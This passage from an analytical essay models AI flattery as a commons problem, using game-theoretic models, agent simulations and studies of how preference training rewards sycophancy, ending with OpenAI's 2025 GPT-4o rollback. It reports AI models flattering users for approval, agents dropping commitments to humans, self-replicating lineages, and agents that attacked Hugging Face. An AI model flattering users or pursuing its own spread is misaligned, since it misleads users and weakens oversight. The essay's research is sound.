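Providers may also care less about approval that comes later. Suppose the loss of 5 consists of 1 a year for the next five years. A provider that values each year's approval at 90% of the previous year's counts the loss as 3.7, which raises the threshold share from 20% to 27%. A provider that values it at half the previous year's counts the loss as 0.97, which is less than the gain of 1, so it would flatter even if it served every user.

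Training can make an agent more short-sighted than its provider. If the reward depends only on the rating of the current answer, training gives no weight to later approval, however patient the provider is. To change this, the provider would have to add a later signal to the reward, such as whether the user is still satisfied after a year.

The effect of impatience depends on how fast the stock recovers. In the illustration, the growth rate g doesn't affect where the stock settles, because the agents put in less effort when regrowth is slow. The growth rate does matter if they discount the future. In the standard fishery calculation, a single agent with discount rate r leaves a little more stock in place only if the extra growth, g(1 − 2R), is at least r, so it holds the stock at (1 − r/g)/2. With g at 20% a year and r at 10%, that is a quarter, compared with a half without discounting. If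 r is as high as g, the agent runs the stock down to nothing even without rivals.

Slow regrowth also delays repair. With an illustrative g of 20% a year, a stock that nine agents have reduced to 1/10 needs about 22 years without exploitation to recover to 9/10, while a stock that one agent has halved needs about 11.

Users who notice flattery can punish it. If they catch a fraction p of flattering acts and the agent loses F in approval each time, it gains from flattery only when sL + pF is less than b. The agent with a tenth of the interactions loses 0.5 from the shared damage, so an expected penalty of another 0.5 removes its reason to flatter. With F = 5, users would need to catch one act in ten.

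They would also need to know which assistant to blame. If the woman's café fails and she blames assistants in general, all three lose her approval, and each bears only its share of the penalty. If she can tell which of them misled her, competition may work in her favour, as it provably does in some models.

### When every agent retrains on the same users

The agents in the illustration know how their own effort affects the stock, but many providers simply retrain on recent data. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies models that change the data they later learn from. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several learners. Each learner chooses a model to minimise its own loss, which is how badly the model does on its data, and those data depend on every learner's model. In one example, several navigation apps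 forecast travel times and drivers change their routes in response, so each app's forecasts affect the traffic that all the apps observe.

A set of models is a performatively stable equilibrium if each learner's model is the best one for the data the whole set produces, so retraining changes nothing. Each learner takes the data as given and ignores how a different model would change them, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it would take that effect into account. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends performative stability to agents that learn from rewards. It scores an alternative policy in the environment that the existing policies have produced.

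In terms of the one-act test, a provider that just retrains acts as though s were zero. It ignores even its own share of the damage and flatters whenever flattery brings an immediate gain. A monopoly that retrains this way has no more reason to hold back than one of a hundred rivals, so a large share leads to restraint only if the provider looks ahead.

An invented example shows how the number of assistants matters. Suppose users want 2 units of praise at first, and each unit that any assistant gives makes them want 0.3 units more. In every round, each assistant retrains to give as much praise as users wanted after the last one. A single assistant settles at about 2.9 units, two settle at 5 each, and three settle at 20 each. Four assistants that start from no praise never settle, giving 2 units each, then 4.4, then 7.3, and continuing to rise.

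Narang and colleagues prove that when a quantity ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium and repeated retraining reaches it. Across all learners, ρ combines how strongly the data respond to the models with how strongly the best models respond to the data. In the praise example, ρ is 0.3 times the number of assistants, so the condition holds with three assistants (0.9) but not with four (1.2). The theorem also requires the data to change smoothly as the models change, and the losses to have a well-defined lowest point.

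With three assistants, each one gives exactly as much praise as users want at equilibrium, so its loss is zero. But users now want ten times as much praise as they did at the start, which is a poor outcome for them. Because the equilibrium harms none of the assistants, it is not a tragedy of the commons among them.

Learners that do allow for their own effect on the data are harder to analyse. Narang and colleagues can guarantee a single Nash equilibrium only under stricter conditions, including a ρ below one-half. In their example of two election forecasters whose predictions affect turnout, one of these conditions holds if each forecaster affects its own data much more than its rival does. Large spillovers between agents, which make a commons dilemma more likely, therefore make it harder to prove which outcome the agents will reach.

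Retraining can also swing back and forth instead of settling. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades move. Each learner has some influence over the outcome, as a fund does through its capital. Under some technical conditions, if the learners adjust their models slowly enough, they reach a stable equilibrium that also minimises their combined loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the stable and best outcomes coincide only under certain assumptions, including one about how the data respond to the models.

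However, Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed learning speed, a simple version of their model becomes chaotic once the learners' total influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there are infinitely many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. This can happen however slowly each learner adjusts, because enough additional learners will push the total influence past the threshold.

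In a simulation with a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, neither the predictions nor the losses ever settled. The simulation's formula implies that the equilibrium becomes unstable at a total influence of about 8.5. Halving the learning rate raises that limit to about 18.

The chaos result does not transfer directly to flattery. In Piliouras and Yu's model, predictions move the outcome away from what was predicted, so the learners keep overshooting. Flattery instead moves users' wishes towards what the assistants already provide. If retraining fails to settle, steady escalation is therefore more likely than chaos, as with the four assistants.

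*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the limits on how many learners there are and how much they influence the data. It requires bounded losses and a no-regret learning method, meaning that each learner's average loss eventually becomes no higher than if it had used the best single model throughout. The resulting stability is weaker because it applies to the mixture of all the models the learners have used over time, and the latest models may not be stable on their own.

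An example with one learner shows why this helps. The outcome is 0 whenever the learner predicts more than one-half, and 1 otherwise. If the learner retrains only on the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on the whole history, its predictions settle near one-half.

A stable outcome can still be a bad one. If each assistant can give at most 50 units of praise, the four assistants that never settled before all end up at 50. By then users want 62, so no assistant can reduce its loss by giving less, and the outcome is stable. Farina and Perdomo note that in some cases from earlier work, the stable solution has the highest possible loss. Narang and colleagues left open the question of how stable and Nash equilibria compare with the best outcome for all the learners together. Even that comparison would include users only if some learner's loss reflected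 what happened to users.

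## How selection among agents and the state of the resource affect each other

The agents in the models above change their behaviour, but none disappears or multiplies. In a market, the mix of agents changes too. If flattering assistants gain users, the extra flattery wears down those users' preferences or trust, which may change which assistants they choose next. Models of this loop can produce endless cycles, permanent collapse or lasting restraint. The outcome depends heavily on whether people who have heard a lot of flattery want less of it or more.

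### How a strategy spreads

The usual tool is replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Shu and Fu (2022), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Bimatrix Games*, write out the case of two strategies. If x is the share of agents that show restraint, and the rest exploit the stock, then

change in x = x(1 − x) × (payoff to restraint − payoff to exploitation)

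Suppose candid and flattering assistants each start with half of all conversations, and flattery has a constant payoff advantage of 0.1 a month. The candid share at first falls by 2.5 percentage points a month. It reaches 23% after a year and is below 3% after three years. It never quite reaches zero, but a strategy that has died out can't return under this equation, because the equation doesn't introduce strategies that no agent is using.

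In biology the payoff is the number of offspring, but a strategy among AI agents can spread when users adopt an assistant, when developers copy a rival, or when a provider retrains its model on recent ratings. If the retrained model replaces the old one everywhere, all of the provider's users can encounter a previously rare behaviour overnight.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define reproduction in terms of computing power. An individual is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Individuals that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. An individual's offspring are the copies that its revenue and the attention it attracts can support in the next cycle.

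Behaviour can also spread without anyone copying an agent. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. One agent posted its findings on a message board, along with a mistaken theory of how its task was scored, and later agents accepted the theory. Chassang compares this to the spread of memes, ideas that pass from mind to mind as genes pass from parent to child.

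The replicator equation fits these processes only roughly because it assumes a very large population whose members meet at random. If three companies supply most of the assistants in a market, one company's training decision can change x by a third in a day.

### A game that changes with the stock

The flatterers' advantage in the example above was fixed. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* points out that in a fishery, the advantage of intensive fishing over light fishing varies with the number of fish left, which depends in turn on how many boats fish intensively. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) combined these two effects in a feedback game, where payoffs depend on a stock that the players' strategies change.

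The payoffs in this example come from Ostrom's game between two herders. When the stock n is full (n = 1), the players face a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 10 for mutual restraint, P = 0 for mutual exploitation, T = 11 for exploiting a restrained partner and S = −1 for showing restraint while the partner exploits. When the stock is empty (n = 0), the two strategies swap payoffs, so restraint is the better choice whatever the other player does. For n between 0 and 1, the payoffs are a weighted average of those in the two games.

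Against a restrained partner, restraint therefore pays (1 − n)T + nR and exploitation pays (1 − n)R + nT. The difference is (1 − 2n)(T − R). The same steps give (1 − 2n)(P − S) against an exploitative partner. Since a fraction x of partners are restrained, the average advantage of restraint is

(1 − 2n) × [x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)]

With the herders' numbers, T − R and P − S are both 1, so the advantage is 1 − 2n. Restraint has a higher payoff when the stock is below half and a lower one when it is above half.

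Because of the swap, two restrained players earn 11 each on a ruined pasture but only 10 each on a healthy one. This does not affect the dynamics, because the replicator equation depends only on the difference between the two strategies' payoffs, but it means that the payoffs don't measure how badly off anyone is when the stock runs out.

The stock changes according to

change in n = n(1 − n) × [−1 + (1 + θ)x]

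Here θ is how fast a restrained agent restores the stock, relative to how fast an exploitative one depletes it. Unlike the stock in the earlier illustration, this one does not regrow on its own, so if every agent exploits it, it falls until nothing is left.

Both equations are at rest when x = 1/(1 + θ) and n = 1/2. With θ = 2, one restrained agent can make up for two exploitative ones, so the stock holds steady when a third of the agents are restrained. From any other mixed starting point, the system circles this point. If the stock and the shares respond at the same pace, x(1 − x)² × n(1 − n) stays constant throughout, which makes it possible to calculate the whole cycle from one point on it. A population that starts with a stock of 0.9 and a third of its agents restrained goes through these stages:

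| Stock | Restrained share | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | Exploitation pays better, so restraint declines and the stock starts to fall |
| 0.5 | 6% | The stock is still falling, and restraint begins to pay better |
| 0.1 | 33% | Enough agents are now restrained for the stock to recover |
| 0.5 | 73% | The stock is still rising, and exploitation begins to pay better |

The population then returns to its starting point and repeats the cycle. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) prove in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* that this happens from every mixed starting point except the resting point, as long as T exceeds R and P exceeds S. This remains true if each agent deals only with a fixed number of neighbours.

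Over a full cycle the stock ends where it began, which requires the restrained share to average exactly 1/(1 + θ). For the same reason, the stock in this example averages one-half. Making restrained agents better at restoring the stock therefore does not raise its average level. If θ rises from 2 to 4, the average restrained share falls from a third to a fifth, and the larger share of exploiters offsets the improvement, so the stock still averages one-half.

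### Growing swings and collapse

The neat cycles depend on the exact symmetry between the two games. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, use a more general version with four separate incentives:

- With the stock empty, restraint has an advantage of a if everyone else is restrained and b if everyone else exploits.
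- With the stock full, exploitation has an advantage of c if everyone else is restrained and d if everyone else exploits.

When a, b, c and d are all positive, there is still a resting point with x = 1/(1 + θ). A calculation from Gong and colleagues' equations shows that small swings around it die out if ad < bc and grow if ad > bc. In the symmetric game, a = c and b = d, so ad = bc and small swings neither die out nor grow. A slight change in the payoffs would make them do one or the other.

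Comparing ad with bc shows roughly whether each strategy does better when it is common or when it is rare. If each does better when others are using it too, so that a exceeds b and d exceeds c, any movement towards restraint or exploitation reinforces itself and overshoots, and each swing is larger than the last. If each does better when it is rare, movements slow down as they proceed and the population settles.

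Flattery may well have a bandwagon effect of this kind. A user whose other assistants all praise her café plan is probably less receptive to candour than one who is used to hearing about rent, which would make d larger than c. The swings would then grow, unless restraint has the opposite tendency when the stock is empty.

As the oscillations grow, the system spends longer and longer near the extremes, with the stock almost full and then almost gone. Weitz and colleagues named this the "oscillating tragedy of the commons." *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin, 2019) describes the sequence. In a healthy environment, the population rapidly abandons cooperation, and the environment degrades. Cooperators then re-establish themselves and improve it, and defectors invade again. The resource always recovers, but that may be little help to someone who needs it during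 one of the long depleted periods.

According to Gong and colleagues, the model of Weitz and colleagues ends with an empty stock under most payoffs. The outcome depends most on the sign of b. If b is negative, an agent that shows restraint while everyone else exploits an empty stock does worse than they do. No agent then has a reason to be the first to show restraint, so a population that reaches this state stays there.

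A positive b may not be enough for the stock to recover. Suppose b is 1 but a is −3, so that restraint is advantageous when few agents adopt it but not when it is common. When the stock is empty, the restrained share then settles at a quarter. With θ = 2, the stock recovers only if that share is more than a third, so it stays empty. If a is −1 instead, the share moves toward one-half and the stock grows back.

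Gong and colleagues also let agents switch strategy at random, which they call mutation. For AI agents, this could represent a developer trying something different or a retrained model behaving in an unintended way. When ad exceeds bc, some mutation rates produce a stable cycle that the population approaches from almost any start. If mutation is not too rare, the cycle stays well away from an empty stock, because there are always a few restrained agents that can spread when conditions favour them. A market in which every provider copies the same successful product would lack this protection.

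In later work, the environment can also change on its own. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, credit Tilman and colleagues with extending the framework to stocks that renew themselves, decay, or have a tipping point. Mandal and colleagues, who let players respond to their partner's previous move, also find conditions that produce stable cycles.

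### If depletion favours exploitation

All of these recoveries begin because restraint becomes the better strategy when the stock runs low. Reversing that assumption changes the outcome. If the advantage of restraint is k(n − n*), where k is positive and n* is a stock level between 0 and 1, restraint is the better strategy when the stock is above n* and the worse one when it is below.

The resting point remains at x = 1/(1 + θ) and n = n*, but it is now a saddle. The system moves towards it from starting points on a dividing line and away from it from all others. A small fall in the stock makes exploitation more attractive, which lowers the stock further, and a small rise has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the symmetric game when R exceeds T and S exceeds P. Unless it starts on the dividing line, the population ends up with either everyone restrained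 and a full stock or everyone exploiting an empty one.

The dividing line can be calculated for θ = 2, n* = 1/2 and k = 2, which is the herders' example with its sign reversed. When the stock starts at 0.9, restraint takes over if more than 6% of agents start out restrained. It takes more than a third when the stock starts at 0.5, and more than 73% when it starts at 0.1. A small share of candid assistants could therefore be enough to protect users whose preferences are still sound, but the same share would die out if introduced after those preferences had degraded.

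For users, the original sign corresponds to fatigue with flattery. People who have had too much praise stop believing it, or learn how it harmed them, and look for an assistant that will tell them unwelcome truths. The reversed sign corresponds to growing demand for flattery. People who have become used to praise find candour unpleasant and rate it lower than before. Experiments on users are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

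Both effects could occur in the same person. The woman with the café might grow sceptical of compliments about her business plans but come to expect them about her writing.

Fatigue also requires users to notice that something has gone wrong. If they never do, flattery keeps the same advantage whatever the state of the stock. The share of candid assistants then shrinks as it did in the first example, where it fell to 3% in three years. The stock declines with it from any starting point, even if users don't demand extra flattery.

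The work on shared human knowledge described earlier raises a similar worry about collapse, but there firms that cut junior jobs, or AI in general, deplete the resource, and no agent has to compete for approval. The loss of expertise could reinforce itself if firms short of experts relied more on AI and trained even fewer people. A single candid and accurate assistant could start this process if it were good enough to make junior staff look unnecessary, so teaching agents not to flatter would not solve the problem.

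### Agents that police one another

Feedback games treat agents only as strategies. Chassang instead studies a population of AI agents that run on a language model and read their principles from a written constitution. In an imaginary farming economy, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and each must trade with a partner to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms, which inherit its constitution. Agents that give beer away grow more slowly, so selection works against generosity.

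Agents can resist this by refusing to trade with selfish partners, because each can read its partner's constitution before deciding. Chassang first analyses the game with replicator dynamics and finds that a simple boycott breaks down. In a population where everyone shares and refuses partners who don't, an agent that shares but trades with anybody does just as well as the rest. Such agents can therefore become common, and selfish agents then have plenty of partners. Adding a rule against trading with these indiscriminate agents only recreates the problem, because agents can drop that rule without doing worse.

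A recursive rule avoids this by requiring agents to refuse any partner that lacks the rule itself. An agent that relaxes its constitution in any way then loses its partners. Chassang proves that a population of these "norm enforcers" drives out small groups of mutants.

The proof covers one small invasion of a very large population. Enforcers are much less secure in a finite population with continual mutation. Suppose they give half of their beer to humans. Enforcers and selfish agents don't trade with each other, so selfish agents with a share u of the population grow in proportion to u, and enforcers in proportion to half of 1 − u. Selfish agents therefore grow faster once they exceed one-third of the population, while enforcers who start out in a selfish population must exceed two-thirds. The population will cross the lower threshold by chance more often. By Chassang's formula, when mutations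 are very rare, a population of ten agents spends 512 times as long in the all-selfish state as in the all-enforcer state. The ratio is even higher for larger populations.

Chassang's remedy is to make enforcement conditional. "Pragmatic" enforcers share and boycott only while they hold a large enough majority. Otherwise they keep their beer and trade with anyone, as selfish agents do, so being in a minority doesn't put them at a disadvantage. If the model includes only pragmatic and selfish agents and the thresholds are suitable, a population of any size spends at least half of its time in the all-pragmatic state as mutations become rare.

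Chassang then ran the economy with language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. Each starting constitution had ten runs, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds. In every round, 40 farms changed hands and each farm had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. Agents also revised their own constitutions to record what they had learned about seeds. All the starting constitutions told agents to give humans half of their beer, though the pragmatic one lowered this to 30% when the partner made no commitment to share.

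| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans | Total beer to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, trades with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Shares, refuses selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The recursive rule gave humans a larger share than the simple boycott did but hardly any more beer, because agents turned down so many trades that total production fell. The pragmatic version did better on both measures, though its lead in total beer was only borderline statistically significant, with p-values of about 5%.

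Sharing declined in all four treatments, and in the first three it averaged about 6% over the last 20 rounds. Agents seldom became purely selfish, but their commitments to humans weakened, became more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seed yields. Chassang thinks the theory's assumption that mutations towards and away from generosity are equally likely was too optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. The 40% turnover and 25% rewriting rate, which Chassang chose to keep the simulations cheap, also speed up the decline, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how long real agents would keep sharing.

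The farming game differs from a commons because beer that goes to humans brings the agents nothing in return, now or later. When all the agents turn selfish, humans bear the whole loss and the agents lose nothing as a group. In fact, the population that started with unconditional sharers ended up investing the most in expansion. Generosity is harder to sustain here than restraint is in a fishery, because fishers have a common interest in the fish.

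The boycott is also hard to apply to competition for approval. Barley farmers need hops farmers, but three chat assistants that serve the same woman don't need each other, so a candid one has nothing to withhold from a flatterer. Agents that buy services from other agents would have more leverage, but they would still need to check that a partner acts on its published principles. Chassang acknowledges that this may be difficult without access to companies' internal information.

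The closest predecessor to Chassang's paper is a 2024 paper by Ely and Szentes about natural selection among artificial agents in a decentralised economy. Humans remain in charge in that model, but Chassang says that they struggle to police agents that promote themselves, because an agent's price need not reflect what it contributes, and that the production of final goods eventually collapses. This model is closer to the problem of approval than the farming game is, because a user rating an answer also can't yet see its true value.

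### When users' support favours candid agents

In Lo and Zhao's model, humans play the role that trading partners play in Chassang's. An aligned AI instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to replicate itself. Aligned instances make humans better off, which lets people support more AI. This benefit goes to every lineage, including those that did nothing to produce it, so the helpful lineage gains no advantage over its competitors, just as Hardin's herdsman gains none by sparing the grass.

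Human support can favour alignment when people direct it at the instances that helped them. Lo and Zhao suppose that a shock, such as a flaw in shared model weights or an infrastructure failure, occasionally hits every instance of a lineage. Humans restore each damaged aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Aligned instances then work as insurance because, although they slow the lineage's growth a little in normal times, more of them survive a shock.

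If a shock occurs in a fraction p of generations, humans choose perfectly, and a lineage can't repair itself, selection favours a lineage in which a fraction p/c of the instances are aligned (or all of them, if p/c is above 1). With shocks in 2% of generations and a 10% disadvantage for aligned instances (c), that is one instance in five. A lineage with no aligned instances would lose everything at the first shock, while one with many more than a fifth would grow too slowly between shocks.

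The result is sensitive to targeting mistakes. When s falls from 100% to 90% in this example, Lo and Zhao's formula gives a share of about 8% instead of 20%, because self-directed instances now receive some restoration without having given anything up for it. Below about 86%, the formula gives zero. Even with perfect targeting, alignment also disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. Rewards in normal times are more effective, because selection favours full alignment even without shocks if an aligned instance can expect enough extra reward to offset what it gives up.

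Human support can be a common-pool resource. If people have a fixed capacity for restoring AI systems, each new instance leaves less of it for the others. As the AI population grows, the insurance that alignment provides becomes less valuable, and lineages that can keep growing without human help eventually stop aligning altogether. This can happen without any lineage becoming more capable or less dependent by design.

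Lo and Zhao also simulate a human population whose growth depends on how AI behaves. More people can restore more AI instances, which favours alignment, and alignment in turn helps the human population grow. This reinforcing loop resembles the saddle in the reversed feedback game and also has two lasting outcomes. In one run, five early shocks slowed the AI population enough for alignment to rise and humans to flourish. In another run with identical settings, there was only one early shock, so AI expanded too fast and the human population dwindled. In 52% of 1,000 runs with these settings, alignment reached the level that humans needed within ten human generations. This figure is not a forecast, because the effect of AI on human growth is an assumption of the model.

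Lo and Zhao assume that s is at least one-half, meaning that people are no more likely to support a self-directed instance than an aligned one. This condition on targeting is hard to meet where agents compete for approval, because a user who likes flattery may give a thumbs-up to the assistant that flatters her, and so support self-directed instances more often than aligned ones. If s is below one-half, an aligned instance does worse than a self-directed one both in normal times and after a shock, and selection removes it even if users are generous with their support.

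Users also face a collective problem, because a user who checks her assistants' advice and moves her subscription to the most accurate one spends her own time improving assistants for everyone. Lo and Zhao model these careful users as a separate type that incurs a cost to target its support accurately. If everyone shares equally in the benefits, this type dies out. If careful users keep part of the benefit to themselves, they can survive, but only above a critical mass, because a few of them have no effect on how AI lineages behave. In the example with 2% shocks and a 10% cost, even perfectly accurate users would have to make up more than 71% of the population before selection favoured any alignment.

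## How training on approval rewards flattery

The models above assume that flattery wins an agent more approval than candour does. In the one-act test, this extra approval is b, and if b were zero there would be no dilemma. Whether flattery has this advantage in practice depends on what raters and users reward and on how training uses their choices.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user holds a false belief, as the woman does about her rent. Each possible answer either endorses the belief or corrects it. They define reward tilt as the reward model's average score for endorsing answers minus its average score for correcting ones. Light training makes the model endorse the belief more often if the tilt is positive, and correct it more often if the tilt is negative.

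For training of any strength that fully optimises its objective, their result amounts to this:

odds of endorsing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) over endorsing answers) ÷ (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

In the earlier example, where raters preferred the warmer answer 60% of the time, training raised the odds of that answer 58-fold. A model that gave the warm answer 1% of the time before training would give it 37% of the time afterward, while one that gave it once in ten thousand answers would stay below 1%. Preference training therefore amplifies flattery a model already produces, but has little effect on a model that almost never flatters.

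Stronger training can also reverse the change in how often a model endorses the belief, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 90% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 5. Endorsing answers then average only 0.5. If a model starts out endorsing the belief half the time, weak training (β = 10) lowers that rate slightly, to 49%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 85% because the charming answers dominate, although a provider looking only at average scores would expect it to fall.

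Raters' choices between endorsing and correcting answers determine which kind the reward favours. If those choices follow the formula that reward models use, the reward favours endorsement on average when the raters' average log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer are positive. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for endorsement. For example, if raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, yet the reward favours correction on average.

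If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly whichever side the user is on. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement. A supportive answer may feel kinder even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but it would apply to every thumbs-up from a live user.

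One study tested how often reward models score answers that support the user above answers written to be accurate. The questions came from sets of trivia and common misconceptions, with an added user who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's earlier one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored them. The supportive answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

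The researchers also had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on the others. Most prompts tilted towards correction. Part of the measured tilt may reflect tone, since the supportive answers probably sounded more encouraging and the researchers did not control for that.

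### What raters' choices contain

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in the preference data itself. They used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user in 41,783 examples where the user had made a claim. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of a set of 299 answers.

The examples came from three datasets. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of a public website. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Community Alignment records choices made by people in five countries. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

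| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of these figures are close to the 60% in the invented example. But in that example, the two answers were otherwise equal and the agreement was undeserved. Real answers differ in many ways, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

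Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. When users made a valid factual claim, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Raising the stakes roughly doubled the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena but sharply reduced it in HH-RLHF.

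These results count against the idea that people generally reward flattery. Whether they do depends on the claim, on who is rating and on what the provider asks them to judge. But a model might still learn to flatter even when raters choose well. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will usually be correct to reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users who are wrong as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the datasets to check it.

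One study found that a provider can introduce pressure toward sycophancy without any human raters. The researchers had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that applied these rules, and compared the results with those from rules that favoured the opposite values.

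After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end the rewarded models had the higher rate for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

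### Whether users prefer the result

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's ratings and then asked some of the same people to judge the models. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned for a blind comparison of four models.

One of the four models was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, which already included Meta's own preference training. The researchers trained a second version on everyone's ratings, and a third that also learned each person's preferences. They trained both with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The fourth model had no extra training but received a description of the user with each request.

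Each participant talked to all four models on four topics, including a controversial issue and their own emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the individually trained model 5.8 points above Meta's version and the one trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. They said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually trained model and 33 cents more for the one trained on pooled ratings, although no one actually paid.

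An AI grader then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. One was relationship-seeking, which meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The table shows how much the two trained models differed from the other two on each trait, and how much each trait added to a rating with the other traits and answer length held constant. Multiplying these two numbers gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the difference in ratings.

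| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per point of the trait | Implied gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Training thus increased two doubtful traits, and people rewarded both, but they rewarded useful detail more. The trained models also gave longer answers, which people liked. Sycophancy was only associated with higher ratings, so participants may have been responding to something that tends to accompany it. They gave their ratings within minutes of the conversation, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether they would think on reflection that it had benefited them.

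Sycophancy also spread between model and user within a conversation. When the model was more sycophantic in one turn, the user tended to be more so in the next, and the effect of the user on the model was somewhat stronger. Kirk and colleagues see a cycle in which training amplifies whatever wins approval, and the features this crowds out disappear from later feedback.

### Flattery that precedes preference training

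Not all sycophancy comes from this cycle. Before preference training, providers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three families of small open models after each stage of training. Across the nine comparisons, preference training raised the sycophancy score four times, lowered it four times and left it unchanged once. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it.

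This evidence limits how much of the flattery in such models can be attributed to preference training, but it doesn't rule out approval as a cause. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had already been trained on preferences, so flattery could have been passed on through those answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the developers keep their methods private. If this does happen, a provider that trains on a rival's answers can copy the rival's flattery without collecting any ratings. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in all three preference datasets activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

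The results also vary with the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even models with no training beyond text prediction shifted towards an answer the user suggested in the question. The team could test three of these models in conversation, but those three mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The released versions often gave way, abandoning 6% to 52% of the correct answers they had held most firmly.

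In one model family, giving way was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In another, it increased at every training stage. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues would predict such mixed results, since the direction of change depends on the tilt of each provider's data.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one of two posts OpenAI published about what happened, attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback, without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

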